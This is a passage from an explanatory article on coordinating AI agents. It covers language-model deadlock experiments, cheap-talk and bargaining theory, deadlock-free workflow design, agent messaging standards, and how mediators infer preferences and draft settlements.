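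An episode counts as deadlocked if, at the end of any step, the agents hold all the forks and no agent holds two. This test is strict because it measures how often agents reach that state, even though they could still release their forks on the next step. Episodes that run out of time without progress also count as deadlocks.

The researchers tested five models and a baseline that picked legal moves at random. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

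| | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |

In simultaneous mode, no model had a lower deadlock rate than random moves. Random agents avoid a circular wait because they rarely all do the same thing, but as a group they averaged only 0.30 meals per step, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few episodes, most of the intervals overlap, so the table doesn't reliably rank the models.

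The failures in sequential mode are more surprising, since taking turns already breaks the symmetry. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than when all the agents moved at once. In its failed episodes, the agents alternated between waiting and trying to take forks they couldn't get, and none of them held two forks or let go of one. Claude waited on about 36% of its moves, and Gemini on 11%. Gemini's groups averaged 0.057 meals per step, or fewer than two meals in 30 steps for five philosophers, so a score of 0% in this mode doesn't mean that everyone ate.

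The researchers then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks, in simultaneous mode. They ran 30 episodes each with no change, with one round of messages, and with ten agents, and 20 for each other condition.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% (70–95) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
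| Five rounds | 5% (1–24) | 0.53 |
| Prompt with a grabbing order | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Prompt to break symmetry by sometimes waiting | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% (64–95) | 0.15 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% (4–26) | 1.11 |

One round of messages barely helped. Each agent then knows what the others were planning, but they may all change their plans at once. Further rounds let them see the revised plans and settle who goes first. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76% of the time, and communicating required four to five times as many calls to the model.

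The grabbing order, in which even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, added no overhead and produced the most meals with five agents. Random waiting also prevented deadlock but left the agents idle more often. The prompt to predict the neighbours' moves also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at the same time. Waiting is most of what is needed to prevent deadlock, so the result doesn't show that thinking about one another is enough.

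The researchers report results from a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, for only two of these changes, the larger group and the single round of messages. Llama's deadlocks fell from 77% to 17% with ten agents and rose to 93% with one round of messages, although that rise is within the margin of error. Newer models have replaced all five, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The case for an ordering rule is stronger, because its logic holds for any model as long as the agents follow the rule.

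### Announcing plans when interests differ

The philosophers in this example all wanted the group to eat, so they only needed messages to break a tie. Coordinating through messages is harder in the format game, where agent 1 prefers ordinary language and agent 2 prefers a structured format. Each agent gets 5 if both use its preferred format, 3 if both use the other's, and −2 if they use different formats.

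Economists call messages cheap talk if they do not directly affect payoffs, bind no one and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) suggests two tests for whether to believe a stated plan. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who means it would want the listener to believe it. "I will use language" passes both tests when agent 1 sends it. If agent 2 believes the message, it will use language too, and agent 1 then does best by using language as well. If agent 1 planned to use the structured format instead, it would not want agent 2 to believe the message, because their choices would not match.

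When both agents speak at once, though, they can remain deadlocked even if both messages are believable. For example, agent 1 might announce language while agent 2 announces the structured format. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, worked out how much such announcements can achieve. In his model, both agents announce a choice at the same time. If the announcements match, the agents do what they announced. If not, they try again, and if the last round fails, they choose at random, as they would have without talking.

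Suppose there is one round of announcements in the format game. If it fails, each agent can expect *v* = 11/12, the average payoff without talk. Let *p* be the probability that an agent announces its own favourite. Insisting then brings in 5 if the other gives way and *v* if it doesn't. Giving way brings in 3 if the other insists and *v* if it also gives way. The two options are worth the same when

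5(1 − *p*) + *vp* = 3*p* + *v*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (5 − *v*) / (8 − 2*v*).

This gives *p* = 0.66. The announcements match 45% of the time, and each agent's average payoff rises from 0.92 to 2.30. For two rounds, the same calculation applies with *v* = 2.30, the payoff each agent can expect if the first round fails.

| Rounds of announcements | Chance of insisting in the first round | Final mismatch | Average payoff for each agent |
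|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 51% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 66% | 28% | 2.30 |
| 2 | 79% | 19% | 2.85 |
| 3 | 94% | 17% | 2.99 |

A single round of talk more than doubles the payoff, but later rounds add little, because the prospect of another chance makes the agents more stubborn at the start. However many rounds they have, the average never exceeds 3, which is what an agent would get by saying "You choose" at once. A coin toss that both could see would give them 4 each on average. Farrell shows that talk of this kind can't bring about complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest, though the loss shrinks as the conflict gets smaller. If the payoffs were 5 and 4.9 instead of 5 and 3, endless talk would give each agent 4.9, only 0.05 less than a coin toss.

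People behave much as the model predicts. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had volunteers play a game with the same structure. According to Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, the volunteers coordinated 41% of the time without talk, 55% with one round of simultaneous announcements and 63% with three. When only one player could speak, they coordinated 95% of the time, almost always on the outcome the speaker preferred. This method still requires somebody to choose which side speaks.

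The advice changes when the agents agree on the best outcome but it is risky to aim for it alone. In the stag hunt, each of two hunters gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. The players need reassurance, and it helps if both speak. In a similar game that Crawford describes, players reached the better outcome 90% of the time when both could talk, 53% when one could, and almost never when neither could. In theory, these messages deserve little trust, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. Crawford reports that promises to hunt stag were much less credible when the players had a clear incentive of this kind.

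Ellingsen and Östling (2009) are wary of theories that assume perfectly rational players. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* models beginners who think only a few steps ahead. In simple games where both players have the same two choices and the same payoffs, talking often helps them, but it can lower their average payoff when their motives are mixed and the payoff from failing to coordinate is still fairly high. In some other games, talking makes coordination harder because the players have a reason to misstate their plans.

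Communication helps least in the prisoner's dilemma. In the contract example, company 1's promise to use the expensive model is not self-committing, because company 1 does better by breaking it even if company 2 cooperates. The promise isn't self-signalling either, because company 1 wants company 2 to believe it whether or not company 1 plans to keep it. Further rounds of promises would fail for the same reasons.

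This argument assumes that each side cares only about its own payoff. Farrell and Rabin point out that people playing for moderate stakes often seem to want to cooperate if the other person does, which turns the dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. Language models may behave similarly, since they cooperated in almost half of the dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues wrote. But a company that relies on this is vulnerable to a rival whose agent is more focused on its own payoff.

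### When a confirmation goes missing

Lost messages can also prevent agents from coordinating, even when the agents want exactly the same thing. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a tiny chance of losing each message can be enough.

In a version with invented numbers, agents A and B run two parts of a service and should move to a new database together once it is ready. The database has an even chance of being ready today, and only A can tell. An agent that stays with the old database gets 0. An agent that switches gains 10 if the database is ready and the other agent switches too, and otherwise loses 20. If the database is ready, A's computer automatically messages B's. B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. One message in a hundred is lost.

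After dozens of confirmations, it would seem safe to switch. But consider what each agent should do when the messages stop:

- If B has heard nothing, the database is almost certainly not ready, so B stays.
- If A has sent one message and heard nothing back, either that message or B's reply went missing. The message is slightly more likely to be the one that failed (50.25%), because B replies only if it arrives. In that case B has heard nothing and stays. Even if B would otherwise switch, A would lose about 5 on average by switching, so A stays.
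- If B has confirmed once and heard nothing more, it is again slightly more likely than not that its own last message failed. In that case A stays, so B should stay too.

The same step applies after every later message, so neither agent ever switches, although both know that the database is ready and each knows that the other knows. They lack common knowledge, which would require the chain of "I know that you know" to go on forever.

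Agents can fix this by sending fewer confirmations. If A sends a single message and B never replies, B can switch when it receives the message, and A can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 from switching. Endless confirmations do harm because an agent has to treat each missing one as a sign that the other may not switch. Reducing the penalty for switching alone also helps. If it were 5 instead of 20, A could expect to gain about 2.5 from switching even after hearing nothing back, provided that B switches whenever it gets the first message.

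A third party can help by telling both agents the news separately. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* finds that the agents can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. In this example, an agent that receives the news can be 99% sure that the other has it too, and switching would be worthwhile at any failure rate below one in three. *Faulty Communication* shows that, without such help, the problem persists under more realistic timing and in larger groups.

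Real agents are unlikely to reason through dozens of steps like this, but an agent told to act only after a final confirmation may still wait forever.

### Conceding one step at a time

Announcing a plan is a crude way to bargain when compromises are available. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) describes a more structured exchange called the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. They reach agreement if one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. If both proposals meet this condition, a coin toss picks one. If neither does, each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes by offering the other more than before. Agents may not take back a concession, and if neither concedes in a round, the talks end with no deal.

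The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. For that, Rosenschein and Zlotkin use a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which compares how much each agent has to lose. An agent's risk limit is

(gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from its own proposal,

with gains measured from the disagreement point. This is the highest chance of a breakdown that the agent would accept to hold out for its own proposal. The agent with the lower limit concedes, by just enough to make it the other's turn.

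Suppose agents A and B share a computing cluster, and there are five possible schedules:

| Schedule | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 9 | 4 |
| R | 7 | 6 |
| S | 4 | 8 |
| T | 1 | 9 |

Each agent opens with its favourite, and the talks proceed as follows:

| A proposes | B proposes | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | T | 9/10 = 0.90 | 8/9 = 0.89 | B |
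| P | S | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/8 = 0.88 | A |
| Q | S | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/8 = 0.50 | B |
| Q | R | 2/9 = 0.22 | 2/6 = 0.33 | A |
| R | R | – | – | Agreement |

They settle on R, which also has the highest product of gains (7 × 6 = 42). If the number of possible deals is limited, the agents can't haggle forever, because every round brings a concession, an agreement or an end to the talks. But if they can concede by a fraction of a cent, the talks may last so long that a guaranteed end hardly helps.

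The protocol can still fail when the risk limits are equal. In the game between Rust and Go, each agent gains 3 from its own language and 1 from the other's, so both limits are 2/3. If both concede, a coin toss decides and each averages 2. But an agent that expects the other to concede does better to stand firm and collect 3. If both stand firm, the talks collapse and both get 0. When each agent randomizes so that the other is indifferent between standing firm and conceding, each stands firm half the time. The talks then collapse a quarter of the time, and each agent averages 1.5, which is twice the 0.75 they averaged without talks but less than the 2 they would average with a coin toss.

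Zeuthen's rule also assumes that each agent knows the other's gains. In the house sale, neither side knows the other's limit, so neither can tell whose turn it is to concede, and both have reason to understate how much they would mind a breakdown. An agent whose user has forbidden any concession can't follow the rule.

### Workflows that cannot block

A designer who controls all the agents can rule out some deadlocks before the agents start. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a programming language for this purpose. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The designer describes the whole group's workflow in one text, and software derives each agent's program from it. Each instruction to send a message comes from the same line of that text as the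 matching instruction to receive it, so no agent waits for a message that nobody was due to send.

Decisions are harder to handle, because an agent may not know what another has decided. In one example, a planner draws up a plan and decides whether a human should review it. If so, the reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator, while an executor carries out the plan and sends the orchestrator its result. If the orchestrator takes messages as they arrive and the executor finishes first, the orchestrator picks up the result when the workflow requires the critique, and the run can't finish as intended. Bollig and colleagues therefore give each decision a single owner. The software adds messages in which the owner tells every agent involved which branch it chose, so the orchestrator knows to take the critique first.

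The resulting programs are deadlock-free, meaning that there is a way to complete a run from any point it can reach. Bollig and colleagues proved this and checked the proof by computer. The proof treats each call to a language model as a black box that returns an answer, so the guarantee holds whatever the model writes. It assumes that the answer arrives and that every loop eventually ends. A model call that never returns would still block any agent that depends on it, and the researchers leave time limits to future work.

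A language model can also write the workflow while the system is running. In a small test, Bollig and colleagues asked six models to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators, and rejected any workflow that broke the workflow language's rules. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow at the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four ran to the end without blocking but returned the wrong number, which shows that the guarantee against deadlock does not extend to correct answers. Three weaker models never produced a valid workflow in up to eight attempts per run. Current models would probably do better.

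A workflow can likewise finish without settling a dispute. In another example, two language models read a patient's notes and judge whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. They exchange verdicts and reasons, then reconsider, until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they still disagree, the workflow returns "unknown". The guarantee covers who sends a message to whom and in what order, so two agents can exchange every message correctly and still disagree. For a medical diagnosis, "unknown" may be better than a forced agreement. For the three agents with one backend, a similar result would leave all three users without a migration.

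### What message standards leave open

Agents from different organisations seldom run a workflow that one designer wrote, but they can share a message standard. A prominent one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card listing its skills and how to connect to it. Another agent can then send it a task, and A2A defines statuses for that task, such as working, completed, failed, rejected or waiting for more input. Messages can carry text, files or structured data, and neither agent has to reveal its memory or tools. The Model Context Protocol, another widely used standard, mainly connects agents to tools and data.

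A2A covers how one agent asks another to do something, but not what should happen when their aims conflict. It has no rule about who may claim a shared file first, and no procedure for when two agents give contradictory tasks to a third. It also doesn't set out how to make a counteroffer, when to concede or how to bring in a mediator. Two agents can follow A2A correctly and still deadlock. If each has given the other a task and won't finish the one it received until it gets the other's result, both tasks can show as "working" indefinitely. Developers can add rules for such cases as extensions, but these help only if both sides adopt the same ones.

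An older standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents went a little further. In the early 2000s, this industry body defined message types for making, accepting and rejecting proposals, and fixed message sequences for tenders and auctions. Agents then had a shared vocabulary for bargaining, but each developer still had to decide when an agent should give way.

*MPAC*, the protocol from the demonstration with Alice and Bob, partly fills the gap by having agents announce changes before making them, so that overlaps are found early.

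## How a mediator learns what each agent wants and finds a settlement

By announcing their plans early, two agents can learn that they are in each other's way, but not which outcome would suit them both. To propose such an outcome, a mediator needs a model of what each agent wants (an objective model), which it can build from what the agents say, what they do, or which of two drafts they prefer. The model gives a number for how much each agent values each outcome, and another for its disagreement point, which is what it gets without a settlement. The mediator can then look for an outcome that every agent prefers to no settlement.

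### One dispute and four outcomes

Suppose agents A and B share a computing cluster and disagree about how to divide its processors (issue X) and storage (issue Y). A runs heavy calculations, so it values all the processors at 70 and all the storage at 30. B handles large files, so it values all the processors at 30 and all the storage at 70. Either agent could instead rent a smaller machine, which would be worth 40 to it. Both agents demand all the processors and storage, and the talks stall.

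| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| No settlement | 40 | 40 |
| Each gets half of X and half of Y | 50 | 50 |
| A gets X, B gets Y | 70 | 70 |
| A gets Y, B gets X | 30 | 30 |

A mediator with a wrong model of what the agents want can do worse than one with no model. With no model, it could propose the even split, and both agents would do better to accept than to walk away. With a correct model, it could get them 70 each. But if its model has the weights reversed, it will offer Y to A and X to B, expecting each to get 70. Each would get only 30, so both would refuse.

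The mediator's model doesn't have to be precise. A mediator that put the weights at 55 and 45 would still find the best deal, because it would know which issue each agent cares about more. A refusal can also help the mediator correct its model. If both agents turn down an offer that should have been worth 70 to each, the mediator has good reason to swap the weights and try again, unless it suspects they are holding out for more.

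When several deals beat the disagreement point, the mediator needs a rule for choosing among them. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the deal with the highest product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Economists call this deal the Nash bargaining solution. Giving X to A and Y to B scores (70 − 40) × (70 − 40) = 900, while the even split scores 10 × 10 = 100.

Nash derived the product rule from four requirements. No other available deal may be better for both agents than the chosen one. If the agents' positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Changing the units of an agent's values must not change the deal, so A can't gain by doubling all its numbers. And removing deals that weren't chosen must not change the choice. If the agents can also agree to settle by lottery, only the product rule meets all four requirements.

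The rule doesn't always maximise the total gain. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so the total would be higher if Bill kept it. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, and their product would fall from 60 to 56.

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. A mediator usually has to find them out.

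### Asking, and why agents lie

The simplest way for a mediator to learn what each agent wants is to ask. A ranking isn't enough, because it shows that agent A prefers X to Y, but not how much Y would make up for losing some of X. INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* explains that the Nash bargaining solution depends on the strength of preferences as well as their order.

A mediator can measure how strongly agent A wants an issue by asking it to choose between gambles. The mediator sets A's value for getting both issues at 100 and for getting neither at 0. It then asks whether A would rather have X for certain or a 50% chance of both, and otherwise neither. If A chooses X, the mediator raises the chance, and if A chooses the gamble, it lowers it. If A is indifferent when the chance is 70%, X is worth 70. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven questions find the value to within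 a point.

This works only if A answers honestly, and A can do better by lying. Suppose the agents can divide each issue in any proportion, and A claims to value X at 41 and Y at 59. By that account, X alone is barely better for A than no settlement, so the product rule compensates it with part of Y. If A gets all of X and a share *y* of Y, the rule maximises

(41 + 59*y* − 40) × (70 − 70*y* − 40),

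which gives *y* = 0.21. A's true value for this deal is 70 + 0.21 × 30 = 76, and B is left with 56. A could also bluff about its disagreement point. If it gave its true weights but claimed that it could get 65 elsewhere, it would end up with 74 and B with 61.

B can lie too. The table shows what happens if each agent either tells the truth or claims to value its favourite issue at 41 and the other at 59.

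| | B is honest | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 70, 70 | 56, 76 |
| **A lies** | 76, 56 | 40, 40 |

If both agents lie, the mediator gets the weights reversed and offers the deal worth 30 to each. Both refuse it and get 40 each. This is a game of Chicken, in which each agent wants to be the only liar.

An agent also needs to know the other side's weights to lie well. If B is honest, A does even better by claiming 31 for X and 69 for Y, which gets it 78. But if A claims 29 and 71, the rule gives it none of X and 71% of Y, worth only 21 to it. An agent unsure of B's weights would be safer lying less.

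Agents can sometimes lie about what they want and still reach a good deal. Suppose both agents claim to value X and Y equally. Many deals then look equally good to the mediator, including the one that gives X to A and Y to B. If both agents ask the mediator to break the tie by choosing that deal, each gets 70, and neither could gain by changing its reported weights. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) describes a more general result of this kind by the economist Joel Sobel. For a large class of two-agent bargaining rules, some equilibria in which agents misreport lead to the same division as a market in which each starts with an equal share. A mediator can't count on this, since other equilibria may be worse.

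A more reliable approach is to use an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each agent does best by reporting its preferences truthfully. In the cluster dispute, the mediator could ask each agent only which issue it cares about more. If the answers differ, each agent gets the issue it named, and if they match, the agents split both issues evenly. A then does better by telling the truth whichever issue B names. If B names Y, A gets 70 by truthfully naming X and 50 by lying. If B names X, A gets 50 by telling the truth, while a lie would win it Y, which is worth 30.

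To get this honesty, the mediator accepts a cruder model of the agents' objectives. Suppose A valued issue X at 90 and the other issue at 10, while B valued them at 55 and 45. Both would name X as their priority, and the even split would give them 50 each. If A instead got 65% of X and B got everything else, A would have 58.5 and B about 64. The mediator misses this deal because it does not ask how strongly each agent prefers X.

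### Deals that no mediator can guarantee

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in an important class of negotiations, no procedure can both make agents honest and find every worthwhile deal.

In the main example, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent negotiate over one item. Each agent knows only its own side's value for the item, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one possible procedure, both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus about 8. If the seller's value is 30 and the buyer's is 70, the seller asks for 45 and the buyer offers 55, so they trade at 50. But if the values are 40 and 60, the seller asks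 for about 52 and the buyer offers about 48, so they miss a deal worth 20.

A mediator could do this exaggerating for both sides. It would ask them for their true values, work out the prices they would have named, and apply the same rule. The seller would report 30, and the mediator would enter 45 on its behalf. The seller would have no reason to lie, because if reporting a different value helped it now, naming the matching price would have helped it in the original game, and 45 would not have been its best choice.

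The same argument, which economists call the revelation principle, works for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure. If a procedure can achieve an outcome in equilibrium, so can an incentive-compatible procedure, in which agents report honestly to a mediator. So to show that no procedure can reach a goal, it is enough to show that no incentive-compatible one can.

Myerson and Satterthwaite used this shortcut to show that no procedure can always bring about trade exactly when the buyer values the item more. Their proof makes these assumptions:

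- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and the two values are statistically independent.
- Each value could lie anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about the item and their average monetary gain, and are indifferent to risk.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

The last assumption is crucial because the mediator could solve the problem by subsidizing trades. It could charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so both could safely be honest and would trade whenever a deal was worthwhile. But if the seller's value were 40 and the buyer's 60, the buyer would pay 40, the seller would receive 60, and the mediator would lose 20. When values range from 0 to 100, the mediator loses an average of 16.7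 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

Without a subsidy, no procedure in this example can do better than completing the deals worth at least 25. The simple rule that each side names a price and they split the difference achieves this. Only 56% of worthwhile deals go through, but these are the most valuable and account for 84% of the possible gains.

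Some negotiations can avoid the loss that the theorem describes. If a mediator knew that the seller of a house would always accept less than $230,000 and the buyer would always pay more, it could propose that price. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal.

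The theorem also assumes that agents bargain as shrewdly as they can, and language models may not. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now an old model, haggled as buyer and seller without knowing each other's limits. They traded about 92% of the time, compared with a theoretical limit of about 74% for rational agents in related models. That is consistent with the theorem, because agents that concede readily will miss fewer deals. They may also get worse terms from a tougher opponent, so their owners have reason to make them tougher.

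### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A mediator can learn what agents want by watching what they do instead of asking them. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the rewards that would make observed behaviour sensible, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a given reward. If agent A keeps queuing for processors while storage is free, it probably values processors more, though it may just not know that the storage is free.

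Past settlements can also be ambiguous evidence. In *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011) study what settlements can reveal when neither the agents' values nor their disagreement points are known. Suppose two agents divide 100 by the product rule and care only about their own shares. A 60–40 split shows that the first agent's disagreement point is 20 higher than the second's. But the disagreement points could be 20 and 0, which leaves 80 to gain from a deal, or 55 and 35, which leaves only 10.

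In an early example, *M³RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained a "mind-aware" manager to direct workers whose preferences and skills it had to infer from their behaviour. The manager had its own goals and paid the workers, so it was not a mediator in the sense used here, but a mediator could use the same method to build its model of the agents' objectives.

In one of two simulated tasks, four workers gathered resources on a map. Each worker preferred one type of resource but might not be able to collect it. A manager offered the workers contracts that named a type of resource and a bonus of 1 or 2. The manager earned 3, minus the bonus, for each item a worker collected under contract.

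For each worker, the manager kept a record of how often that worker had achieved each goal at each bonus. Every new result moved the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards 100% or 0%, so a success would raise an estimate of 50% to 55%. A second component, the mind tracker, combined this record with what the worker had done so far in the current episode. Shu and Tian trained it partly by having it predict the worker's next action. The manager also sometimes gave a worker a random goal for a whole episode to learn what the worker could do.

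The trained manager earned about as much as one that had been told every worker's true skills and preferences. Its performance fell when Shu and Tian added walls to the map, which made the workers' routes harder to interpret. The drop was largest when workers had new preferences in each episode, because the manager could then learn little about those preferences from past records. The manager performed well when up to about 20% of the workers' actions were random, but less well beyond that.

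Separating skills from preferences matters for mediators too. If an agent agrees to a task and never finishes it, it may be unwilling or unable to do it, and a better offer could help only if it is unwilling. Shu and Tian included workers that accepted contracts they couldn't fulfil. In the main experiments, though, the workers followed fixed rules, so they couldn't learn to feign reluctance to get a bigger bonus, as an agent that knows a mediator is watching might.

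Language models can also infer preferences from a conversation. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024), six GPT-4 agents negotiated over a building project with five issues and 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the possible deals and a minimum score it would accept. A deal succeeded if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. When the agents were instructed to infer the others' preferences before making an offer, 81% of games ended in a successful deal, compared with 60% without that step. Each setting had only 20 games, so part of the gap could be chance.

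Adding another step, in which agents calculated their own scores for earlier proposals, cut the success rate from 81% to 45%. When agents used all the reasoning steps, they tended to propose deals closer to their own ideals. This fits Cobben and colleagues' finding that language models cooperate less when they see payoffs as numbers.

### Improving one draft at a time

Sometimes there are too many possible deals for agents to value each one. A contract with 100 optional clauses, for example, has about 10³⁰ versions. Comparing two versions is much easier. In a method called the single negotiating text, a mediator writes a draft, the parties criticise it or vote on it, and the mediator revises it until the parties accept it or stop making progress.

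Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, tested a mediator with two simulated agents and 100 possible clauses. The mediator started with a random contract and added or removed one clause at a time. If both agents accepted a change, the mediator kept it. Otherwise, it went back to the last version both had accepted. This method reached 98% of the best possible total value when the value of each clause was independent of the others, but only 87% when clauses affected one another's value.

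A mediator may have to go through a bad draft of a contract to reach a good one. Suppose one clause makes agent A send data in a new format, and another makes agent B read that format. Together the clauses would help both agents, but either one alone would break the connection. If the mediator drops every draft that makes the agents worse off, it will never reach the version with both clauses.

Klein and colleagues first tried having the agents themselves accept some worse drafts early on, a technique called simulated annealing. When both agents did this, their combined payoff rose to 98% of the maximum. But an agent that accepted only improvements could exploit a more flexible partner, getting 99% of its own maximum while the partner got 51%. Each agent did better by accepting only improvements, whatever the other did, so the method led to a prisoner's dilemma.

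The researchers then made the mediator flexible instead of the agents. The agents could reject any draft they disliked, but the mediator sometimes kept working from a rejected draft, though less often over time. The agents also marked each vote as strong or weak. A strong acceptance counted as 1, a weak acceptance as 0, a weak rejection as −1 and a strong rejection as −2. The mediator kept a change if the two votes added up to 0 or more, so a change could pass if one agent strongly accepted it and the other weakly rejected it. This method reached about 99% of the best possible total, although each agent gave only two bits of information per draft.

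An agent could exploit this system too, by marking all its votes as strong. Klein and colleagues found that capping the number of strong votes didn't help, because an agent could save them for the end. They had more success limiting how often one agent could get its way over the other's objection, so that neither agent was ever more than three such wins ahead. The table shows each agent's result as a share of the best it could have achieved.

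| | No limit (A, B) | Limit of three (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| A exaggerates, B honest | 0.93, 0.66 | 0.78, 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.79, 0.79 |

With the limit, an agent does better by being honest whether or not the other agent exaggerates. An exaggerator uses up its wins on changes that hardly matter to it, while an honest agent mostly wins when it has a lot to gain. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern for several ways of exaggerating, including lying only near the end, but they did not prove that no lie could succeed.

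The method is also slow. Agents that accepted only improvements settled after about 100 drafts, but annealing took about 800. Every vote reveals something about an agent's preferences, so the agents must trust the mediator with their answers.

### Language models that write the drafts

Klein's mediator needed so many drafts because it changed clauses at random. A language model can write sensible drafts from the start and predict how each party would vote, so it has to ask for fewer votes.

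*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, built at Google DeepMind to mediate among people and named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second, the objective model, predicted how each person would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

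The participants then ranked a few of these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the machine used to produce revised versions. They preferred the winning revision to the original statement 64% to 68% of the time. Minority opinions, held by 29% of a group on average, had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

In a separate test with 75 groups, one member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. The human mediators weren't professionals, and neither side's statements went through a round of criticism.

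The process also changed people's minds, moving groups closer to agreement. In the main experiments, the majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. Opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the mediation process may matter more than who carries it out.

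AI agents may not respond like this. The participants were free to change their minds, and endorsing a statement did not commit them to anything. An agent with orders to migrate a backend to Rust can admit that Go has advantages and still be unable to agree to use it.

Later systems use AI agents to represent people. In *Habermolt* (2026), each user has an agent that can propose statements and ranks everyone's proposals. A voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons picks the winner. Users can correct a mistaken model of their objectives by editing what their agents write, and the system then updates the result.

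Generating more drafts doesn't necessarily produce a better one. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the Habermas Machine's method with Gemma 2 9B, a small general-purpose model. Statements were scored on how well they fitted the different opinions, and the scores were about the same with 50 candidates as with one. A simpler method of picking the best of several drafts scored better throughout. Extra drafts may help only if the system can predict which ones people will like. Language models produced these scores, and people might have judged the statements differently.

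Mediator.ai, a service launched in April 2026, tries to apply Nash's rule to disputes such as how founders should divide a company. According to Clauday's *Mediator.ai pairs Nash bargaining with LLMs to systematize fairness*, a language model learns each side's needs through conversation, then compares draft agreements from each side's point of view and revises them until it finds none better. The service uses comparisons because language models are poor at assigning absolute values. But Nash's rule depends on how much better one draft is than another, so the mediator still has to turn those comparisons into strengths of preference. Clauday reports no tests of how accurately it does this.

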